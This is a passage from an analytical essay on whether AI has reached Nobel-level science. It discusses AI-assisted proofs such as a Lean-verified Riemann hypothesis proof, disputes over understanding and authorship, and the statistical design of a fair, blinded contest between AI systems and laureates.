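The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler setting, in which the task is to limit the number of solutions, *N*, of an equation. Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and made it vanish *m* times over at each one. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree *D*, so

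*m* × *N* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D*/*m*

The more repeated zeros he could force without raising *D* too much, the tighter the limit. But repeated zeros depend on differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem and steered the work to a setting where they might carry over. There, he and Claude tried to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would use a thousand links. Alpöge says that dozens of such moments followed, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

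On this account, both made decisive contributions, and an episode from August supports that. Someone at the company had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed. According to Anthropic, it unintentionally produced a better bound in a related question about the zeros. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports an improvement from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, and quotes the company as saying it does not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis. Three months later, Claude succeeded with Alpöge's guidance. The guidance probably mattered, although the model may also have improved in between.

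The collaboration looks like level 2 on King's scale, because a person directed the research throughout. It is also poorly documented. Alpöge's note is four pages long, and Claude compiled its rough timeline afterwards, starting from 6 October.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

The checking, by contrast, was about as good as checking gets. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can test whether each step follows from the last. It came to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after confirming four things:

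1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

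A proof could still include what it is supposed to prove as a hidden assumption. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by listing every assumption behind the main theorems and finding only three, all standard in Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result in a separate run at the University of Waterloo.

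Communication is the weak point. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only code. Alpöge had generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages but decided it would be inappropriate to post it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from AI, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. But five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

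The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, hasn't paid. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The delay is due to these rules, not to doubt about the proof.

### Permanents and unit distances

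Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. For a square grid of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The permanent is harder to compute for large grids, even though it looks simpler without minus signs. For a grid with 30 rows, both formulas have about 10³² terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in roughly 9,000 multiplications. The new theorem establishes that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

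The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both companies supplied versions of their proofs that Lean can check. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Two companies proving the same theorem is decent evidence that the result is repeatable, but it is slightly weaker than it looks because the second company may have learned from the first that a proof was within reach.

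In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Fanatical Futurist's *Mathematicians raise the alarm of AI threats to profession as tech encroaches* (2026) mentions the announcement as background to the mathematicians' protests. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points forming two equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n* to any fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements with more pairs than this limit allows and proved that they work, and outside mathematicians checked the argument.

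The three results differ in importance. The Erdős problem was famous among specialists, but solving it would probably not win anyone a Fields Medal without other work. A young mathematician who had single-handedly proved the Riemann hypothesis, however, would be an obvious choice for the medal. On the output reading, AI has therefore contributed a great deal to work of prize-winning quality in mathematics. Whether it has met King's standard is less clear, because the most important of the three results is also the one with the strongest evidence of human guidance.

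### Is a solved problem the achievement?

Many leading mathematicians think that counting solved problems misses the point. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (posted by Tao, 2026). Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems a week earlier, referring to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The medallists accept in their statement that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

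Their complaint is that if companies train AI to maximise the number of solved problems, that number may stop measuring mathematical understanding at all. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a detailed Chinese news report, sets out the argument. Solving a famous problem has usually meant finding a new method or concept, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it, sometimes decades later. Solving problems is therefore both a way to reach understanding and a proxy for it. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, likewise calls human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

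The obvious reply is that mathematicians ranked these results highest. The Clay institute put the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem on its list of seven in 2000, long before an AI could solve either. Deciding only now that solutions don't count for much would look like changing the standard after the fact. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a different reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding change. Nguyen works for one of the companies under criticism, but he has a good example. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb.

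The medallists can answer that mathematicians ranked the problems so highly partly because they expected the solutions to bring new ideas. When only people solved problems, the solutions and the ideas came together, so nobody had to decide which deserved the prize. The Riemann proof has provided a solution without the new ideas, at least for now.

But mathematicians have previously honoured a proof that took them years to understand. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, was so terse that other mathematicians needed about three years to fill in the details. They still offered him a Fields Medal, which he declined. Perelman, however, understood his own proof and could lecture on it.

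King suggests a useful test from the computer scientist Donald Michie. A machine has explained a discovery if people who learn from the explanation can then do things they couldn't before. If number theorists start using chains of theta lifts to prove theorems of their own, the proof will have brought understanding as well as an answer. It could take years to find out whether they do, though the drop from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days is encouraging.

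### Who is the author?

If AI did much of the work, someone has to decide who gets credit for it. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) describes three competing practices. The Leiden Declaration, which 16 researchers drafted and the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

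The best argument for human-only authorship is that an author has to answer for mistakes, which a model can't do. King thinks legal responsibility should stay with people, but credit should go to whoever made the essential intellectual contribution. An AI would earn credit if it produced the key idea, the decisive proof or experiment, and the central interpretation, and if the discovery probably wouldn't have happened without it. King's rule is clearly better for measuring ability. Always crediting people would hide an AI's contribution, and a company's signature hides how its staff and its model divided the work.

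Outsiders rarely get the records needed to apply the rule. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that attribution breaks down when agents make thousands of decisions without human involvement. Commercial secrecy adds to the problem. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's coverage of the Leiden Declaration.

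Missing credit can also make an AI look more original than it is, because if a proof depends on an idea that a person had already worked out, the AI did only the rest. The 25 medallists complained that companies had rushed out solutions without citing earlier work, which raised serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement set off such a dispute. Alpöge is unusually open about the earlier work he drew on. He says that an argument in one of OpenAI's results struck him at once as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. Credit for the Riemann proof may therefore extend to a rival company's model and to whoever was guiding it.

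### Physics, chemistry and medicine

None of these proofs is in a subject that has a Nobel Prize. AI's greatest successes came in mathematics first because a mathematician can settle a question by reasoning, and a computer can check the reasoning in hours. Physicists also need experiments. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), the Russian version of a New York Times article, cites Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, as saying that a theory can be completely consistent and still not describe nature. Greater intelligence could not have confirmed the Higgs boson without an accelerator, for example. Near-perfect scores on physics calculations such as those in TheoPhysEval don't remove this obstacle.

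Even a finished experiment may not show whether a hypothesis is wrong, because a result that contradicts its prediction could also come from a faulty background assumption, instrument, sample or analysis. King wants AI systems to test these possibilities separately, for example by running a control that should give a known result. Biology experiments often involve many such possibilities, and checking each one can take weeks.

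The limited supply of experiments also reduces the value of more ideas. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and its staff already think of 50. An AI that adds 10,000 more helps only if the best 20 on the longer list are better than the best 20 on the old one, and if somebody can tell which they are.

AI has nevertheless contributed to laboratory experiments. Omar Yaghi shared the 2025 chemistry prize for porous crystals that can trap water or carbon dioxide. His group gave ChatGPT a page and a half about their chemistry and the checks they needed. He said at Lindau that most of its suggestions were obvious, but that a few were ones the group would never have thought of. After three rounds of experiments over two weeks, the group had a material three times as crystalline as any in the literature. Such work used to take years, he said.

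This is impressive, but it is a laureate's own account in a lecture. People also chose the goal, wrote the brief and picked out the useful suggestions, and the result improves a type of material Yaghi had already helped to invent. Another system, Robin, proposed a new medical use for an existing drug and interpreted the laboratory data, but people had to carry out the experiments. Both cases fit level 2, and neither discovery is nearly as important as those that typically win a Nobel Prize.

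There seems to be no discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine that specialists credit mainly to an AI and rank with past prize-winning work. Committees now often wait decades to award a prize, so the lack of an obvious candidate is better evidence that AI has not produced such work than the lack of a prize would be. In experimental science, though, even a great result from 2026 might not yet look like a candidate.

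### What laureates think of AI

Several laureates have directly compared AI with scientists. Grove (2026) interviewed a group of them around the Lindau meeting for *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, and they disagreed sharply.

Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 chemistry prize, was the most impressed with current AI. He said it had risen from the level of a junior research assistant to that of a doctoral student, then a postdoctoral researcher, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was now "equivalent to a colleague". Levitt won for computer models of complex molecules. Much of his work is therefore programming, which AI does especially well, and an experimentalist might rate the same tool lower. Craig Mello, who shared the 2006 medicine prize, expects AI eventually to run entire research programmes without people, particularly if it has a robot body.

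Stefan Hell, a 2014 chemistry laureate, doubts that AI can recognise which findings matter. He compared AI to the Vikings, who reached America centuries before Columbus but whose voyage changed nothing. He said some scientists have come very close to a Nobel-winning discovery but missed its significance. Walter Gilbert, who shared the 1980 chemistry prize, worries that models repeat errors from the papers they draw on and that researchers who rely on them will all ask the same questions. He thinks big discoveries happen when an experiment turns up something the hypothesis did not predict.

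Mathematical results from 2026 have refuted the strong form of the claim that AI cannot go beyond existing knowledge. Two laureates made versions of that claim early in the year. Roger Kornberg, the 2006 chemistry laureate, told Kumar that AI "is limited by existing knowledge", and Duncan Haldane, a 2016 physics laureate, said that language models basically report what is already known. Gilbert's worry about errors also has little force where a computer can check every step, though it still applies in a laboratory.

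These successes do less to weaken Hell's objection. Mathematicians had labelled the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and the Erdős problem as important decades before any AI attempted them, so no AI had to recognise their importance for itself. Nobody has properly measured how well AI chooses problems, and the laureates' views on it are educated guesses.

Yaghi, whose laboratory uses AI every day, told Grove that when answers are plentiful, choosing good questions will be "a lot more challenging than finding the answers". He doesn't expect AI to matter more than people in prize-winning research during his lifetime. He said this in July, four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but he was talking about chemistry, where a new material still has to prove useful.

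## What would a fair comparison with laureates require?

A controlled contest between laureates and AI would be better evidence than the laureates' impressions, but each choice in its design changes what the result means. The contest described here is for the own-field reading, and judges decide whose research is better.

### Who represents the laureates?

The obvious competitors are living laureates, but most of them are long past the work that won them the prize. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, worked out how old 525 science laureates were when they did that work:

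| Average age at the prize-winning work | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done before 1905 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 37.6 |
| Work done after 1985 | 50.3 | 46.3 | 45.0 |

The later averages could be off by five or six years either way, because few people had won by 2008 for such recent work. Laureates also wait for the prize after doing the work. *664位自然科学类诺奖得主，走过了怎样的基础研究之路* (杜 and 王, 2026) gives 67.9 as the average age of science winners between 2001 and 2026. The six winners of 2026 ranged in age from 54 (Karl Deisseroth) to 95 (the chemist Henri Kagan).

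It isn't clear how much a laureate's age matters. The average age at which physics laureates made their prize-winning discoveries rose by 13 years within a century, which would be unlikely if scientific ability peaked at a fixed age. Jones and Weinberg found that this average followed changes in the length of training and in the share of theoretical work, and that theorists made their discoveries about 4.4 years earlier than experimentalists. Li and colleagues also found no significant drop in the number of papers laureates published in the years just after the prize. Still, beating a group of 85-year-olds wouldn't show much about how an AI compares with laureates in their prime.

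The alternative is to pick younger scientists by their early record. One existing list is the MacArthur Fellows, Americans who usually receive their award early or midway through a career. *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* compares 119 scientists from that list with the 72 science laureates of 2004 to 2013. Scientists chosen this way would be at or near their peak, but hardly any will win a Nobel Prize. If one scientist in 10,000 becomes a laureate and a selection method finds future laureates at 100 times that rate, 99 of every 100 people it picks will still never win.

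If the average laureate is only in about the top 2 per cent of scientists by ability, as seemed plausible from the career data, a well-chosen group without prizes could be just as able. The best choice is probably a group of younger scientists that includes a few recent laureates, to check that the laureates and the others perform alike. However, nobody could honestly report the result as a victory over Nobel laureates. The Einstein test avoids the ageing problem by using past discoveries, but it has the same leakage problems as any test on old knowledge.

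### What should the two sides have in common?

A fair comparison must first give the AI and the laureates the same amount of time, and that time must be long. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* gives an average of 111 papers for each physics laureate, of which 1.5 were prize-winning, and 262 for each chemistry laureate, of which 1.6 were. A few months chosen at random from a laureate's career would therefore usually contain no prize-winning work. A short contest would compare the AI with a laureate's work in a normal year, which is a much easier standard than the work that won the prize.

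Giving humans and AI equal budgets changes the question more than giving them equal time. On TasteVal, a human attempt cost about 32 times as much as an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, so equal budgets would give the AI about 32 attempts for every human one. That is the right comparison for a funder deciding whom to pay, but it is much weaker evidence of which is smarter.

Assistants are harder to match. Channing and Ghosh (2025) point out in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that stories of lone geniuses tend to leave out the assistants and technical staff who did much of the work. Laureates also depend more on colleagues as they get older. Li and colleagues found that they wrote far fewer papers alone after the prize, so working without a group would be unfamiliar to them. One solution is to give the laureate and the AI the same technicians, who receive written instructions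 and don't know whether a person or an AI sent them. But this takes away the laureate's conversations at the bench, and it suits the AI, which works through written instructions anyway. Letting the laureate keep a trusted group would be more natural, but then the group's skill would count as the laureate's.

Instruments are simpler, since both sides can have the same number of hours on the same equipment. Computing needs two limits. The first covers simulations and data analysis, and should be the same for both sides. The second covers the computing power needed to run the AI itself, and the organisers should set it at whatever one copy uses in the agreed working time.

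### One attempt or thousands?

Without the limit to one copy, a company could run thousands of attempts and submit the best. Suppose the AI and the laureate are exactly equal, so that every attempt by either is equally likely to be the best. If the AI makes *N* attempts and the laureate makes one, the AI's best attempt wins with probability

*N* / (*N* + 1)

With 1,000 attempts it wins 99.9 per cent of the time, although the two are equally good.

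Even a much weaker AI would usually win if the best of its 1,000 attempts were compared with a laureate's single attempt. Suppose the quality of attempts follows a bell curve with the same spread for both, and the AI's typical attempt is two standard deviations worse than the laureate's. A single attempt by the AI would win about 8 per cent of the time. But the best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the AI's typical attempt, and would win almost nine times in ten.

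These figures apply only if somebody can tell which attempt is best. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this with very little computation. In biology, each attempt may need a separate experiment, and if people choose the winner, their judgement is part of the result. A fair rule would let the AI try any number of ideas within its limits but require it to choose one result itself before any judge sees it. The organisers should also publish the number of attempts.

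### Choosing the problems

The organisers should choose the problems, or the rule for drawing them, before anyone starts. Otherwise they can quietly drop the ones that went badly. CASP, the contest that demonstrated AlphaFold's ability, is a good example. Every two years its organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published, and all the entrants predict the same shapes. Channing and Ghosh credit this regular common test with helping to make AlphaFold possible.

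CASP works because every protein in it has a shape that someone can measure. A research problem may have no answer, or one that the available equipment can't find, and a contest of only solvable problems would favour a competitor who never gives up. Suppose there are 100 problems, 30 of which have no answer. Erin solves 45 and says she can't settle the rest. Frank solves 50 and gives confident wrong answers to the other 50. If only correct answers count, Frank wins. If each wrong answer loses a point, Erin still has 45 and Frank has 0. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, but some penalty seems right, since a wrong result can waste years of other people's work. The organisers can make some unanswerable problems themselves, for example by removing the signal from a set of measurements.

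Assigned problems don't test the ability to choose a good problem, so in half the contest each side could pick its own within the field. The judges would then have to compare answers to different questions, which would make their verdicts less reliable.

A claim about "most" fields also needs a list of fields. The 114 areas in the Ioannidis study could serve, but Lab Manager's *Nobel Prize-Winning Work Is Concentrated in Minority of Scientific Fields* notes that ophthalmology, emergency medicine and environmental engineering have no prizes, so no laureate could represent them. A list of only the areas with laureates would lean heavily towards subjects such as particle physics and cell biology. Either list is defensible if the organisers publish it in advance, along with the number of wins that counts as "most", such as six out of ten. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing a claim to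 what the evidence supports, so if all six wins came in theoretical subjects, the claim should be only that the AI beat laureates in those subjects.

### Why the judges must not know who did the work

A laureate's name makes a paper look better. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured this effect with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 economics prize, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. The paper wasn't online, so reviewers couldn't look up who had written it. The main part of the experiment went like this:

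1. The editor of a finance journal invited researchers to review the paper without naming an author.
2. Those who agreed received identical text under Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Huber and colleagues assigned the versions at random to whole institutions, so that colleagues wouldn't compare notes and discover the experiment.
3. Each reviewer recommended rejection, major revision, minor revision or acceptance.

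| Name on the paper | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua (unknown) | 101 | 65.4% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

In two other groups, the invitation itself named one of the authors. Across all five groups, the editor sent about 3,300 invitations and received 534 reviews. Among people who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, and 28.5 per cent agreed when it named Inoua.

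In the table's data, a randomly picked reviewer of the Smith version gives a better recommendation than a randomly picked reviewer of the Inoua version about 78 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half. Only the name differs between the two versions, so a fair contest would give 50 per cent.

The judges have to be blind to authorship, because they are supposed to assess the new work alone. A reviewer could defend relying on an author's record, which is some evidence about a new paper, especially where the reviewer can't check every step. In a contest, though, that record is already the reason the laureate was invited. The experiment used a single finance paper, and a name might matter less for a mathematical proof, but even an effect half as large could easily decide the contest. Nobody knows in advance which way an AI's name would push the judges, since some would be impressed and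 others suspicious.

Blinding also has to be compulsory. When IOP Publishing strongly encouraged authors to anonymize their submissions but didn't require it, more highly cited first authors were less likely to do so, according to *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which covers 156,015 submissions to 57 journals.

Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote an entry, because an AI's prose or a laureate's favourite method may reveal it. An editor who isn't a judge could rewrite every entry in the same format, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas, though this may spoil a beautifully written argument. The judges should also guess at the end who wrote each entry, because guesses much better than chance would show that the blinding had failed.

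### Judging importance before history does

The importance of a scientific result can take decades to become clear. Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 physics prize for climate modelling he did in the 1960s, as Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* recounts. A contest can't wait that long, so it needs a substitute for importance that can be measured early, and there are three main candidates.

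Expert ratings are the quickest way to compare AI research with laureates' work. *Is novel research worth doing?*, an analysis of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers' recommendations had little connection with a paper's novelty. The analysis wasn't specifically about prize-winning papers, and novelty isn't the same as importance. But discoveries that change a field are usually novel, so expert ratings may undervalue them if reviewers give novelty little weight.

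Citations have a better record, but still not a good one. Eugene Garfield, who pioneered the use of citation data to study science, found that the 50 most-cited researchers of 1967 included two who won Nobel Prizes in 1969. He argued that citations could forecast winners, but Yves Gingras and Matthew Wallace later disputed this, according to *Winners and runners-up alike?* Citations are even worse at identifying prize-winning papers, since hundreds of papers from the same time were cited more than the typical prize-winning paper in the Ioannidis study. Combining a scientist's papers into one number, such as the h-index, doesn't solve the problem. A scientist has an h-index of 50 if 50 of their papers have at least 50 citations each. The h-indexes of 25 recent medicine laureates ranged from 24 to 139, according to *The Slavery of the h-index*, and thousands of scientists without a prize are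 in that range.

Measures of disruption try to capture whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. The usual one is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If everyone who cites a paper ignores its sources, and nobody cites the sources without it, *D* is 1. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported in 2019 that prize-winning papers were on average in about the top 2 per cent by this measure. That sounds excellent, but the average hides big differences. In a 2023 study, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk gave a score of 0.62 to James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons scored −0.22, and Kohn won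 a share of the 1998 chemistry prize for that line of work.

All three measures are also limited by the rarity of prize-winning work. If ten papers in a million win a prize, and all ten are in the top 2 per cent for disruption, they are among 20,000 papers in that group. A paper in the group therefore has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning a prize.

Disruption seems the best of the three measures at identifying prize-winning work, but it needs years of later citations, so a contest would have to begin with expert ratings. Judges could rate the importance of the work blind at the end of the contest, and new judges could do the same after five and ten years. The AI would be long obsolete by then, but the later ratings would show whether the early ones were reliable, which would help with the next contest.

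### How many pairs?

Suppose the judges see one human result and one AI result at a time and pick the better one. If the two sides are equal, the AI should win half of these pairs. The usual standards are a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance (the "power") of finding a real one. If the AI's true win rate is *p*, the number of pairs required is about

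*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

For a win rate of 65 per cent, the top of this fraction is about 1.91 and the bottom is 0.0225, which gives 85 pairs. The AI would have to win 52 or 53 of them. A win rate of 75 per cent would need 29 pairs, and one of 55 per cent would need about 780.

That is 85 pairs per field, or 255 across the three sciences, each with a different laureate. Times Higher Education's *Do great minds think alike?* (2017) put the number of living laureates in science, medicine and economics at about 235, and only 50 of them answered its survey. A list on a personal website, *Longest Lived Nobel PRIZE Laureates* (2026), implies that about 312 winners of all six prizes, including peace and literature, are alive now. If 40 science laureates volunteered, there would be about 13 per field. With 13 pairs, the contest would detect a true win rate of 65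 per cent less than a fifth of the time.

Each laureate could attempt several problems, but someone who does well on one will tend to do well on the others, so the extra attempts add less information. If each laureate makes *k* attempts and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the required number of pairs goes up by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*

With five attempts per laureate and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the contest would need 187 pairs and 38 laureates in each field. At a month per attempt, that would take more than 15 years of laureates' working time per field.

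Judges' mistakes also increase the number of pairs needed. If judges pick the better result only 80 per cent of the time, a true win rate of 65 per cent will appear as 59 per cent, and detecting it takes about 240 pairs instead of 85. A claim about several fields also needs more power in each field than a claim about one. Even with 85 pairs per science and judges who make no mistakes, an AI with a true win rate of 65 per cent in all three sciences would show a significant lead in all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51, where 0.8 is the chance of detecting the lead in one science).

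A contest that relied on living laureates could therefore detect only a very large difference. To detect a smaller one, the organisers would have to use younger scientists who haven't won the prize, even if they found the other arguments for doing so unconvincing.

### With and without the AI

Another approach is to test how much the AI helps a laureate's group, instead of having them compete. The group carries on with its own research, and a coin toss for each project determines whether it may use the AI. Judges who don't know which projects used it then rate the results. Since each group is compared with itself, differences in talent and equipment between groups matter less. If the gain from the AI is half as large as the usual variation between paired projects, about 32 pairs would be enough to detect it.

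The design becomes more informative if the laureate is also absent from some projects, for instance during a sabbatical. In this invented example, the numbers are average ratings out of 10:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the laureate | 4 | 7 |
| With the laureate | 6 | 8 |

The AI adds 3 points to a group that has neither, while the laureate adds 2, so this group would be slightly better off with the AI. When the group already has the AI, the laureate adds only 1 point, which suggests that the two partly do the same job. If the laureate had added 3 points to a group with the AI, each would supply something that the other lacked.

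This method's main weakness is that it measures usefulness rather than intelligence. Many biology groups would lose more from a month without microscopes than from a month without their laureate, but that doesn't make microscopes more intelligent. The two-way table doesn't remove this problem, because a microscope could produce the same numbers. To credit the AI with a laureate's ability, someone would have to check the records to see whether it supplied the ideas or just did the calculations faster. King's criteria also require such records.

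Even if the judges are blinded, the group will know which projects use the AI, and people who are excited about a new tool may work harder on those projects. The group will also carry what it learns from the AI into projects where the coin toss forbids its use, so the measured gain will be too small. If a group already depends on AI, for example because it stopped hiring programmers once the AI could write its software, taking the AI away will hurt the group more than adopting it helped, and the measured gain will be too large.
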